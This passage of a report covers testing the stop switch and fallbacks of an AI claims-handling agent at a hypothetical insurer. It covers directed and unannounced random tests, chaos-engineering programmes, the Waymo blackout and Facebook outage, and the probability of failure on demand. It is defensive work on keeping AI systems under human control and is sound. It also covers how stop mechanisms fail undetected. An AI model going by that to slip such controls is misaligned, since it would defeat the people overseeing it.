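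These failures typically occurred on large clusters, but engineers could reproduce 98% of the full sample on three or fewer machines, and 77% with a unit test, which runs one small piece of code by itself. Finding a failure in advance is harder than reproducing a known one. About three-quarters of the failures required more than one triggering event, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those, so a tester who does not know the order has very many possible sequences to try.

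The sample also leaves out much of what could go wrong at the insurer. Yuan and colleagues drew it from databases of software bugs and acknowledge that users are more likely to report misconfigurations elsewhere. The sample also doesn't cover staff who cannot keep up. The one failure that needed more than a thousand machines was caused by load, when too many clients connected to Redis at once and the whole cluster hung. The study is a good reason to test recovery code thoroughly on a copy first, so that the riskier live tests can concentrate on load, settings and people.

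Two studies from 2026 inject faults into AI systems. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 reports of production incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Of these, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. They sorted the causes into 23 failure modes and built a test system with six components, including a document retriever, a language model and a set of tools. They then injected one fault for each mode and ran 100 trials of each fault with and without every protective measure under study.

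One of the measures was a circuit breaker, which cuts off a component after five errors in 30 seconds and returns a prepared response in its place. It reduced the average spread of a failure from 3.8 components to 0.4. Quality checks on the output passed between components caught 73% of the faults that would otherwise have degraded the system silently. With three or more measures in place, the system recovered in 8.4 minutes on average, compared with 28.7 minutes with basic monitoring alone.

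Paul and Nandy ran no trials in live production, and they call their baseline naive because it lacks even the standard retries that many companies use. The improvement over an ordinary company's system is therefore probably smaller than the one they measured. Their incident reports also suggest a bigger gap between the test system and live service. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing every health check. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, in which time the insurer handles about 100,000 claims, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. Trials that end in recovery within half an hour leave out almost all of that delay.

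Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested a self-healing orchestrator, software that directs an agent's tool calls. It diagnoses a fault and chooses a matching remedy, within a fixed number of attempts. They compared it with four simpler designs on 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools, and injected seven kinds of fault, such as time-outs, unavailable tools and stale information. Across 9,000 runs, the self-healing design completed 98.8% of its tasks. A design that only retried completed 94.5%, one that replanned from the beginning 93.8%, and a fixed workflow 70.1%.

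The average includes many runs without any fault. When a tool was unavailable, the closest of the seven faults to a shutdown, the self-healing design completed 75.3% of tasks and the retrying design 64.4%. In a separate experiment, the tools returned wrong but plausible answers. Designs with no verifier passed on a wrong answer in 13.2% to 17.6% of cases, and adding a verifier to the self-healing design reduced this to zero. But the verifier relied on the same benchmark success criteria that defined what counted as wrong, and the insurer has no equivalent for a new claim.

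Suresh Babu and Agrawal also ran a small check in which a live language model chose which simulated tools to use. All three designs completed every task, so the check showed that the mechanism runs with a real model but not which design was best. Neither of the 2026 studies included a queue of customers or an irreversible payment, and both mainly measured how well software recovers without human help. The insurer can use the studies' lists of faults in its own test copy, but it can learn very little from their percentages about how a real stop would go.

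### How a small live test misleads

When an insurer tests its handover to people on 5% of live claims, staff receive 50 claims an hour. They can decide 100 an hour, so the insurer might conclude that the handover works.

If the insurer stops the agent completely for two hours, the queue grows by 900 claims an hour:

backlog = 2 × 900 = 1,800 claims

After the restart, the agent can work through the backlog at 200 claims an hour, and the staff can add another 100 if they stay on claims:

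time to clear = 1,800 / (200 + 100) = 6 hours

A two-hour stop therefore disrupts the service for eight hours. If the staff return to their other work as soon as the agent restarts, clearing the backlog takes nine hours instead of six.

The smaller test does not reveal this, because no lasting queue forms until more than 10% of claims reach the staff. Tests at 1%, 2% and 5% would all pass and seem to show a reassuring trend. Multiplying the result by twenty does not help either, because the estimated backlog would still be zero.

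The insurer can partly correct for this by reducing the staff in proportion to the traffic. If it sends 5% of claims to 5% of its staff capacity, 50 claims an hour arrive and staff decide five. After two hours 90 claims are waiting, which is a twentieth of 1,800, and they take the same six hours to clear if the insurer scales down the agent's share of capacity too. If the queue grows too long, the insurer can hand all 90 claims back to the full agent, which has enough spare capacity to clear them in about half an hour. This test is a much better rehearsal for the same number of customers. It still misses problems with resources that the whole staff share, such as a login system that slows down when everybody uses it.

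Waymo's driverless cars ran into a limit of this kind in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went out. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

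In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said that some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. It reported that at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Fortune (2025) described videos of some cars stopped in the middle of intersections as other drivers swerved around them.

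Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point, and they logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, including ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of the stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, counts at least 63 retrievals and reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops as cars.)

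The confirmation check hands the decision to people, and it had worked in the small outages. On 20 December the cars still crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the remote workers could not answer so many requests at once. A trial with a few cars would not have tested that capacity. An outsider cannot repeat the insurer's calculation for Waymo, because the company declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. The insurer could use a similar alert, triggered by the growth of its staff queue, long before the backlog reaches 1,800.

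### Exercises at Google and Amazon

Some companies look for such limits by staging large failures. Google's site reliability engineers founded Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. For several days each year, they break live systems and bar key experts and managers from helping. Amazon's equivalent, GameDay, began a few years earlier. Neither is a purely directed test, because staff know months ahead that an exercise is coming, though not exactly when.

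*Weathering the Unexpected* reports that Google started with small exercises in which teams tested only their own services and the tests had to be safe. Some were not very useful, but they got teams to take part. Engineers later took down the main servers for the company's source code and found that several critical functions depended on them and had no second copy. After fixing those, they simulated an earthquake near the Mountain View headquarters by taking down a data centre and disconnecting the campus.

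The earthquake exposed dependencies that nobody had planned for. Some teams tried to move their services from the data centre to their own workstations, which were on the disconnected campus. The login system also failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of those workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over urgent alerts, but the setting that redirected them depended on a system that was down. An approvals system switched over correctly but was useless because all the important approvers were in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers.

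The exercises also exposed problems with written plans. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people did, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40. During a simulated long power cut, a data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for its generators. Nobody knew where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found an employee willing to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. A discussion exercise would probably have missed both problems, since everyone would have assumed that the plan was easy to find and the line was big enough.

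Google's DiRT leaves out services whose owners already know they would fail a test, because an outage would teach Google nothing new, and counts them as having failed. A command centre monitors all the tests under way and can reverse any of them.

At Amazon, Jesse Robbins based the GameDay exercise partly on his training as a firefighter. After briefing the whole company, he had a facility powered off and let staff follow their usual procedures. Sometimes this also disabled the monitoring meant to alert staff to the failure, or the management tools they needed to recover from it. Google had a similar problem when it brought down a facility that turned out to house its paging system. Pages queued up inside, and when engineers reversed the test, thousands arrived at once and nobody could tell which were real.

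A Google exercise could produce about a thousand problems to fix, and the organisers could close 80% to 85% of them with little effort. When the organisers repeated some tests that had caused serious failures two or three years before, staff resolved the problems easily. These accounts come from people who ran the programmes, and none compares outages before and after. They are convincing evidence of the kinds of fault that large exercises find, but weaker evidence of how much more reliable the companies became. DiRT also caused some accidental outages and some loss of revenue.

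### An outage the drills had not covered

When Facebook's services disappeared from the internet on 4 October 2021, the company had long been running "storm" drills, in which engineers took a service, a data centre or an entire region offline. Facebook (2021) acknowledged the day after the outage that it had never simulated the loss of its backbone, the private network that connects all its data centres.

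During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess the capacity of Facebook's backbone disconnected the whole backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the servers that tell browsers where to find its services, and each site withdraws those servers from the internet if it loses contact with the data centres. This is reasonable when one site has a bad connection. With the backbone gone, all the sites withdrew their servers at once, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. Amazon's caches had failed in much the same way twenty years earlier.

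Facebook's engineers then could not reach the data centres remotely, because both the normal network route and the separate emergency one were down. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages had also stopped working, because they relied on the same address servers. The company had to send people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

Restoring services went better than reaching the machines, which the storm drills had not prepared Facebook to do. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return to full load could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. The drills had given engineers practice at managing this risk, and they increased the load carefully, with no further system-wide failure.

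Facebook said it would look for ways to simulate such an event. Cutting the backbone again would cause another outage, but parts of the scenario are much safer to test, such as whether an engineer can still reach one data centre without the backbone or the address servers. The insurer has a similar problem if its duty manager signs in to the stop switch through the same company login as everything else. It could test this by disabling the login for that one manager on a quiet morning and asking her to stop the agent's payments.

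## Unannounced random tests

An unannounced random test gives the insurer's duty manager no warning. When she stops the agent's payments in a scheduled test on a quiet morning, she has probably reread the instructions, and the engineer who wrote the switch may be sitting at the next desk.

Unannounced tests show how responders perform under ordinary conditions. The insurer can find out how long an alert goes unread, whether the person on the roster is awake, whether that person's access still works, and whether they will stop the agent based on the evidence they have. Random timing also corrects a bias in how engineers test. They tend to schedule tests when help is available and to choose fallbacks they already trust, and faults are least likely to show under those conditions.

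Suppose the stop works only when one specialist is at work, because the payment system asks for a code from a device that she keeps in her desk. She works 40 of the week's 168 hours. Every office-hours test passes, however many the insurer runs. A test at a uniformly random hour exposes the fault whenever it falls in the other 128 hours:

128 / 168 = 76%

Two such tests both miss the fault only if both fall in her working hours, so the chance that at least one exposes it is

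1 − (40 / 168)² = 94%

The test has to be both random and unannounced. If the insurer randomly picked 3 a.m. on Sunday but told the team on Friday, the specialist would take the device home for the weekend. If it kept the time secret but tested only during office hours, she would always be there.

Random tests are much slower at finding narrow faults. If the stop fails only during one eight-hour shift on Sunday night, each test has about a 5% chance of falling during that shift, and the insurer needs 15 tests for a better than even chance of finding the fault. At one test a month, that takes more than a year. An insurer that already has doubts about the Sunday shift should schedule a test for that shift.

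### Drawing the times

The simplest method is to have a computer start a test with a 1 in 730 chance every hour, which averages one test a month. The chance is the same however long ago the last test was, so staff can't use its timing to predict the next one. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate.

*Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) recommends the same method for measuring internet traffic. If the gaps between measurements follow an exponential distribution, which is what a constant hazard rate produces, nobody can predict when the next one will come. Regular measurements are open to manipulation, because part of the network could change its behaviour only while being measured. Similarly, a team might tidy up its access rights before every quarterly test.

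The drawback of a constant hazard rate is that some gaps between tests will be long. With an average of three tests a quarter, the chance of a quarter with none is e⁻³, or about 5%. Over three years, the insurer has a 46% chance of at least one quarter without a test. Faults are also more likely to go undetected because the number of tests varies from quarter to quarter. If the insurer ran exactly three random tests in a quarter, the specialist's device would escape notice 1.3% of the time, compared with 10% under a constant hazard rate that averages three.

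A maximum gap between tests prevents quarters without a test, but staff who know the limit can use it to predict the next one. Paxson considers choosing each gap uniformly at random between zero and a maximum, and warns that the next measurement becomes highly predictable as the maximum approaches. With a maximum of 60 days, the chance of a test on a given day starts at 1 in 60 and reaches 1 in 10 after 50 days without one.

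Keeping the constant rate and adding a limit of 90 days gives away less, because only 5% of gaps would otherwise run that long. The insurer can also avoid a fixed deadline. If 76 days pass without a test, which happens in about 8% of gaps, the computer draws an hour at random from the remaining fortnight. Staff may then know that a test is close, but the fortnight contains every hour of the week twice, so the test still has a 76% chance of falling when the specialist is away. (She could defeat it by taking the device home for two weeks.)

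Some organisations will prefer a fixed number of tests per quarter because it is easier to budget for. Paxson notes that this is equivalent to the constant rate unless outsiders know both the number and the period. If staff know that there are three tests a quarter, they can relax until the next quarter once all three are over, which will happen by the halfway point in one quarter out of eight.

Whichever scheme the insurer adopts, nobody should be free to redraw a test time because it is inconvenient. If the coordinator cancels half of the tests that fall outside office hours, the chance that a given test exposes the specialist's device drops from 76% to 62%. The insurer should therefore log every draw and the reason for each cancellation. A few draws should fall in office hours, even though directed tests already cover the working day. If every draw fell on a night or weekend, one test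 would be certain to expose the device, but staff would soon work out that an alert at eleven on a Tuesday morning is never a test.

### Chaos Monkey and its successors

The best-known random test in live service is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down servers while they handle real traffic. Netflix (2011) compared it to poking a hole in a car tyre every week, in the driveway on a Sunday afternoon, to check that the spare is inflated and the driver remembers how to fit it. Netflix wanted its services to survive losing a server at three in the morning without anybody noticing.

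According to Netflix's documentation, the program makes a weighted random choice each weekday about whether to shut down a server in each group. If it chooses to, it picks one at random and shuts it down at a random time between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. By default, according to Netflix's *Configuring behavior via Spinnaker*, a group loses a server every two working days on average and never more than one a day.

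Teams can change the frequency of tests, turn the program off for an application, or exempt particular accounts, regions and sets of servers. *kube-monkey*, a similar program for software that runs on the Kubernetes platform, acts only on applications whose owners have opted in. Exemptions are convenient, but the team that asks for one may well have the fallback most in need of a test.

Chaos Monkey can run for 30 hours a week, all within normal working hours, so a test on its timetable would never happen while the insurer's specialist is off duty. This matters less to Netflix, which mainly wanted to know whether software replaces a lost server automatically, because that software runs whenever the servers do. An insurer whose fallback depends on people can use the same random draw, but its tests also need to fall outside working hours.

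Josh Evans, who directed operations engineering at Netflix, said the company had learned from Chaos Monkey that automatic replacement worked, that servers holding data were a problem, and that surviving the loss of one server was not enough. ITPro's *Netflix lets Chaos Monkey run riot on AWS virtual machines* reports that when Netflix released the code publicly, it wrote that nobody noticed most of the shutdowns but that some still produced surprises. Chaos Monkey seems to have found fewer problems over time. Hochstein (2018) writes in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix* that it had already exposed the weaknesses to single-server failure by the time he arrived. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) gives a reason to keep running it anyway, which is that engineers then continue to design new services to survive the loss of a server.

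In September 2014, Amazon rebooted about a tenth of its cloud servers to fix a security flaw. InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014) reports that the reboots affected 218 of Netflix's more than 2,700 database servers, and 22 of them did not come back online. Netflix's software detected and replaced all 22 with little human help, and the service had no downtime. Netflix had extended Chaos Monkey to its databases a year earlier. Bruce Wong, who managed chaos engineering there, told InfoQ that the biggest obstacle had been psychological, and that once engineers accepted the idea, they just needed to write the right tools. Chaos Monkey was only part of the reason the service stayed up, because Netflix also kept three copies of all its data and had some warning of the reboots.

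Larger, less random tests followed. Chaos Gorilla simulated the loss of a zone, one of the three groups of data centres that Netflix used in each region. Evans reports that the test uncovered hidden settings that blocked the switch to another zone. In some cases the cause was mismatched time-outs, and a service's own fallback prevented the larger fallback from working. Netflix then replaced the sudden outage with a careful, staged evacuation, though it planned to return to true outages.

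Chaos Kong tests the loss of a whole Amazon region. Netflix cannot turn one off, so its engineers redirect users to other regions as if it had failed. Basiri and colleagues say they did this about once a month. Evans acknowledged that it was not a true simulation of a regional outage, because the traffic moved in stages.

Chaos Kong, in which Netflix practised moving its traffic elsewhere, seems to have been useful preparation for a real outage. On 20 September 2015, a fault in an Amazon database service in the eastern United States brought down more than 20 other Amazon services, and some of the internet's biggest sites were intermittently unavailable for six to eight hours. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) describes only a brief dip in its own availability before traffic moved elsewhere, and credits the exercises with finding weaknesses in advance. That account comes from the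 team that ran Chaos Kong, and nobody knows how Netflix would have fared without the exercises.

The exception was Latency Monkey, which slowed down or broke the calls between services. USENIX's *Incident Management at Netflix Velocity* describes how engineers completely lost control of what they had thought was a "safe, little experiment." Evans says some teams opted out, and Hochstein concluded that the tool was too dangerous. Its replacement lets engineers choose which calls fail and for which users. Netflix continued to trigger only the smallest of these failures, the loss of one server, at random.

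### Who knows, and who can call it off

Everyone at the insurer should know that unannounced tests take place and what the rules are. Only the time and scenario have to be secret. *Chaos Engineering*, an O'Reilly book by Netflix engineers, advises companies to tell staff about their experiments and the reasons for them, but to announce the timing of only the first few.

An unannounced test can be run with very few staff knowing about it in advance. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 drills in New York in which an actor walked into an emergency department with signs of measles or of MERS, a dangerous respiratory infection. At most two employees at each hospital knew about the drill beforehand, and they helped arrange it. An evaluator entered separately to observe and time the response. If no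 nurse had assessed the actor within 30 minutes, the team ended the drill and recorded a failure.

The insurer could likewise tell two people about each test in advance, neither of them on duty that week. One would watch the measurements, the other would have the access needed to restore service, and either could stop the test alone. Software should also be able to stop the test when the abort conditions are met. O'Reilly reports that some Netflix experiments meant for a small share of users spread to more of them, and engineers had to make an emergency stop. *Automating chaos experiments in production* reports that error counts were so noisy that Netflix had to raise its automatic stopping thresholds substantially. Queue length is probably a steadier signal for the insurer.

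The testing software can cause failures because it has to access the live system. Hochstein showed an error log in which Netflix's fault-injection code had crashed while checking whether to inject a fault. That code was in a library shared by every application. The insurer should therefore try its testing software on the test copy before running it on the live system at night.

A harder problem is a real fraud that begins during a test. The duty manager shouldn't be able to tell the fraud from the test, but the two coordinators must. They can keep a private list of the false claims they have submitted. An alert about any claim not on the list is real, so they end the test, tell the manager that the alert is real, and leave the agent stopped. Before starting a test, they should also check that no real incident is open. Netflix similarly does not run its automated experiments while engineers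 are moving traffic out of a troubled region, partly because the move upsets the assumptions the experiments rely on.

If the manager asks whether an alert is a test, the coordinators should always tell her to treat it as real. Otherwise every manager would learn to ask first, and in a real fraud each minute of waiting would cost more than $1,600.

Netflix runs its automated experiments only on weekdays from nine to five, so that engineers are there to help. The insurer most wants to test outside those hours, so it has to keep its night tests small in another way. It can let the manager stop the agent completely, prove that every copy has stopped, and restart the agent at once. The stop and the proof take five minutes, and the restart takes ten. At most 250 claims pile up in those 15 minutes, and the agent clears them in an hour and a quarter. This test covers every step up to the proof.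 The insurer can test the long handover to staff separately, in a directed test during the day.

Random tests should exclude some targets. Netflix's software skips experiments on any component that has no fallback or that engineers already know will harm users if it fails, and Google similarly exempts services that would certainly fail. The insurer might exclude claims from people who have lost their homes and claims that are close to a legal deadline. Each exclusion should have an owner and an expiry date, because otherwise the list tends to grow as teams find reasons to exempt their own systems. The insurer also needs to cover the excluded cases with directed tests.

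### Staff, false alarms and customers

Waking someone at three in the morning for a simulated emergency can seem unfair, especially if their manager sees the result. O'Reilly notes that in companies used to tight control over every change, staff may be offended by random disconnections. The insurer can reduce the unfairness by paying for the disturbed night, treating a slow response as a fault in the roster or the instructions, and discussing the result with the people involved. In the New York drills, the organisers debriefed participants after every visit. Of the 50 hospitals they invited, 49 took part, although this shows that the hospitals consented, not that the nurses at the door did.

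An unannounced test shows how a manager performs when startled, which the insurer needs to know because a real fraud would startle her too. It can make competent people look bad, since a manager may fumble the test despite knowing the procedure perfectly well. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns that startled pilots can abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. The sensible response is to simplify the procedure, for example to one button and one phone number, and to practise it in announced drills before surprising anyone.

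Staff can also grow used to false alarms. If the insurer tests once a month and suffers a real fraud once every two years, 24 of every 25 alerts will be tests. A manager who assumes that the latest alert is a test will nearly always be right, so she may respond slowly. She may also stop the agent more readily than she would in a real fraud, because she expects no consequences, and the test would then make her look more decisive than she is.

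The insurer can limit both effects. Its specification already requires the manager to stop the agent within ten minutes or record why the alert is false, and "probably a test" should not count as a reason. The insurer can also plot the time from alert to answer over successive tests, and test less often if the times lengthen. It should count ordinary false alarms along with the tests, since they wear down attention in the same way. Netflix found that teams would lose confidence in its automated experiments if too many reported problems were false, so an engineer checked each finding before passing it on, which was slow and tedious.

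The hospital drills provide some evidence on what unannounced tests reveal, but little on habituation. In the 2015–16 drills, staff masked and isolated the actor 78% of the time, and 19 of the 49 hospitals failed at least one drill. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* (Ali and Williams, 2019) reports that community health centres in the city passed 49 of 50 drills under an easier standard, which required only a mask or a referral to the medical team.

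*Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports 73 more drills across New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. Staff masked and isolated the actor in only 60% of them. The difference between the two results is not a fair measure of decline, because the later drills involved a different disease and a wider range of clinics. Some staff may also have found out about the later drills in advance, so the true rate could be even lower. Both reports measured performance only during the drills, so they cannot show whether staff later responded faster or slower to a real patient.

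The change of disease exposed a different habit, that of asking mainly about travel. In the earlier drills, staff who asked about travel masked and isolated the actor 88% of the time, compared with 21% for those who didn't. In the 2026 script, the actors had not travelled but had caught bird flu from a sick duck in Central Park. Staff asked about travel on arrival in 58 of the 73 drills, but about contact with birds or other sources of bird flu in only seven. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that screening designed for travel-related illness may not yet suit infections that spread at home. The insurer should choose the type of fraud at random as well as the hour, or its staff may learn to spot only one kind of forged invoice.

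Customers have a stronger complaint than staff, because nobody has told them about the tests. The O'Reilly book argues that failures will happen anyway, and that a small, controlled harm now is better than a large one later. It also reminds engineers in medicine that clinical trials experiment where lives are at stake, but the comparison is weak because trial patients normally give informed consent and the insurer's customers have given none. The argument from smaller harm is better, but it justifies only small, reversible harms, such as delaying a claim by an hour. A wrongly refused claim may not qualify if the customer gives up and never appeals. The book itself rules out injecting noise into the sensors of self-driving cars carrying unsuspecting passengers.

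### Choosing between directed and random tests

Each fallback should pass a directed test first, because the insurer learns nothing from an unannounced test of a switch that has never worked. After that, the choice between directed and unannounced random tests depends on whether the result could vary with the time of day or who is on duty, and on how much harm a failed test could do.

A directed test is enough if the result doesn't depend on the time or the people involved. For example, a payment system that rejects a cancelled key on a weekday will also reject it on a Sunday. If the time or the people do matter, the insurer should test at random, provided that it can undo a failed test within minutes and the worst likely result is a delay it can accept. For the full stop, the worst likely result is a failed restart. If the agent stays down for two hours at night and nobody decides claims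 by hand, 2,000 claims will be waiting, and the agent will need ten hours to clear them. An insurer that cannot accept this delay should use only directed tests for the full stop until it trusts the restart.

If a full random test could do too much harm, the insurer can split it in two. It tests the alert, the roster, the access rights and the decision at a random time without warning, and intercepts the order before it takes effect. It then tests the action itself at a planned time. Splitting the test is more worthwhile for fallbacks meant for more serious emergencies, because the insurer needs to know that someone will respond at three in the morning even if it can't risk letting them trigger the real fallback.

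| Fallback | Unannounced random test | Directed test |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | From alert to proof at any hour, then an immediate restart | Any longer stop |
| Cutting off users | A test account that the insurer owns | A real broker who has agreed to take part |
| Throttling, or disabling a capability | 5% of claims, at any hour | All claims |
| Earlier or weaker model | 5% of claims, with payments held until staff have checked them | All claims |
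| Handover to people | Calling in whoever is on the roster to decide 5% of claims | A queue that grows faster than staff can clear it |
| A vehicle's safe stop | The alert and the remote staff's response, with the order to stop intercepted | The manoeuvre itself, in an empty car on a closed road |

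## How often to test, and what a run of passes proves

Suppose the insurer tests its full stop every January, and the stop always passes. In March an engineer gives the agent a second set of access keys, and from then on the stop blocks only some of the agent's payments. Unless somebody notices, the fault will last until the following January, and any fraud that starts in those ten months will continue after the duty manager orders the stop. More frequent tests would find such a fault sooner. The frequency needed depends on how often faults arise and how many of them a test can reveal.

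Engineers have a standard way to calculate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a fallback fails when a real event requires it. They use this method for the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, to which Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches.

### From the test interval to the chance of failure

The simplest version assumes that latent faults arise at a constant rate λ, that only tests reveal them, and that every test finds any fault present, which the insurer then repairs at once. If the stop works at one test, the chance that it has a fault t years later is 1 − e^(−λt). That chance is zero just after the test and rises until the next one. A fraud could start at any point in the interval τ between two tests, so the insurer needs the average over the interval:

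average probability of failure on demand = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

When λτ is small, this is about λτ/2, because a fault arises during the interval with a probability of about λτ and is then present for half the interval on average. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the same figure is the share of time the system is out of action. The following results assume that the stop develops one fault every two years (λ = 0.5 a year).

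| Test interval | Average probability of failure on demand | Days a year with a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 21% | 78 |
| Quarterly | 6% | 22 |
| Monthly | 2% | 7 or 8 |
| Weekly | 0.5% | 2 |

If a yearly test finds a fault, the insurer should also assume that the agent has been running without a working stop for about six months, and check what the agent paid out in that time.

The formula leaves out repairs. If a repair takes two weeks and the agent keeps running as usual during it, the stop is unavailable for another 0.5 × 14/365 = 1.9% of the time. With monthly tests, that nearly doubles the chance of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand ignore repair time only where the equipment is in a safe state during the repair, so the insurer should restrict the agent until the stop works again.

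λ is the least certain number in the calculation. If an insurer has found one fault in two years of testing, the 95% confidence interval for its fault rate runs from one fault in 80 years to nearly three a year, so trying several values is safer than relying on the observed rate. At one fault a year, quarterly tests leave a 12% chance of failure, and the insurer would have to test every six or seven weeks to get back to 6%.

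The insurer can also begin with the chance of failure it is willing to accept. For 5%, the interval is about 2 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.2 years, or ten weeks. The process industry works in this direction. Its periodic tests for hidden faults are called proof tests, and the international standard IEC 61511 requires companies to set their frequency through a calculation of this kind, according to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* The standard specifies that the calculation should be for the system "as installed in the operating environment". (The interval that costs least may be different.)

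A second switch can do more than frequent testing if it fails independently of the first. If both switches have fault rate λ and the insurer tests them together at interval τ, the chance that both are broken is about (λτ)²/3. For quarterly tests that is 0.5%, compared with 6% for one switch. But if a tenth of the faults disable both switches together, the chance rises to about 1%, and these shared faults account for more than half of it. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work, the same 10% share of common faults accounts for about 87% of the probability of failure. A second stop button behind the same company login as the first therefore adds little protection.

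### Tests that miss some faults

This section has so far assumed that every test finds every fault. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen say that such a perfect test must be run under the same conditions as a real demand and must reveal every hidden fault without introducing new ones, and that the repair must leave the system as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but say they are sometimes close enough to reality.

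When they are not, the calculation needs two intervals. A partial test with coverage c is repeated at interval τ. The other faults wait for a full test, which happens at a longer interval T:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ cλτ/2 + (1 − c)λT/2

Suppose that the insurer runs the brief, 15-minute unannounced test from the previous section every month, and that it reveals 80% of the faults in the full stop. The rest, such as an overloaded staff login, show only in a long stop. If the insurer runs a long stop every two years, the chance of failure is

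(0.8 × 0.5 × 1/12) / 2 + (0.2 × 0.5 × 2) / 2 = 0.017 + 0.100 = about 12%

and if it runs one every year,

0.017 + 0.050 = about 7%

The approximation overstates both results by less than one percentage point. Most of the risk in both cases comes from the 20% of faults that the monthly test cannot reveal. Running the brief test every week would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from 12% to about 10%. The insurer would gain far more by raising the test's coverage from 80% to 90%, which would reduce the chance to 7%. Doubling the number of long stops would have the same effect.

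The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes the same point with a shut-off valve. Closing the valve fully would interrupt production, so in HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* the plant does this only once every four years. Between full tests, the plant can run partial-stroke tests, which move the valve a short way to show that it is not stuck. With HSE's illustrative failure rates, the valve has a 3.2% chance of failing on demand without partial tests and a 1.5% chance with partial tests every three months. Hourly partial tests would reduce that only to 1.4%, because they cannot show whether the valve closes fully.

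HSE also gives a rule of thumb that the rate of real demands multiplied by the test interval should be much less than one. Otherwise, real events will expose faults before the tests do. Where a company uses partial tests, the rule applies to the interval between full tests. If an insurer suffers a serious fraud once every two years and runs a long stop once every two years, the product is one, so a fraud is about as likely as a test to be the first to expose a fault that only a long stop would reveal in testing. A yearly long stop halves the product to 0.5, which is still too high for HSE's rule.

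Rausand and Lundteigen observe that plants introduce partial-stroke tests either to improve safety or to save money by running full tests less often. The insurer would face the same choice. With yearly long stops and no monthly tests, the chance of failure would be 21%. If the insurer added monthly tests, it could wait about four and a half years between long stops, but the chance of failure would still be 21%.

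All of this depends on the coverage figure, which is easy to overestimate. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate coverage for partial-stroke tests by listing the ways a valve can fail, weighting each by how common it is, and estimating how likely the test is to reveal it. In their example, the test is given a 100% chance of revealing a valve that does not start to move, 70% for one that moves too slowly, and 0% for one that starts but stops short or leaks when closed. The weighted total is 65%. They then multiply this by a factor for the reliability of the test results, based on a checklist that covers, for instance, whether anyone has defined success criteria and whether the test measures the valve's actual movement. In the example this factor is 0.89, so coverage is about 58%.

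The insurer could do the same with the faults it has listed for its stop. At 58% coverage, even yearly long stops would leave a 12% chance of failure.

HSE inspectors have noticed that tests in chemical plants sometimes miss faults, and HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* gives several reasons. Testing destroys some components, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Companies cannot test others while the plant is running, or without endangering workers. Some faults cannot be tested for directly, and some test methods are inadequate. The insurer has similar limits, since it cannot ask a broker to commit fraud as a test. It should at least record which faults no test will reach, because their share of the risk keeps growing while the system is in service.

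### What twelve passes prove

Twelve monthly tests without a failure are too few to show that the insurer's stop is nearly certain to work, though its managers may conclude that it is.

If the stop fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

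For 12 passes, the bound is 22%. A stop that fails 22% of the time would still pass 12 tests in a row about once in 20 attempts, so a year of monthly passes cannot rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. For more than about 20 passes, the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of passes.

| Claim about the probability of failure | Passes needed, with no failures | Time at one test a month |
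|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 2 years and 5 months |
| Below 5% | 59 | Almost 5 years |
| Below 1% | 299 | 25 years |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 years |

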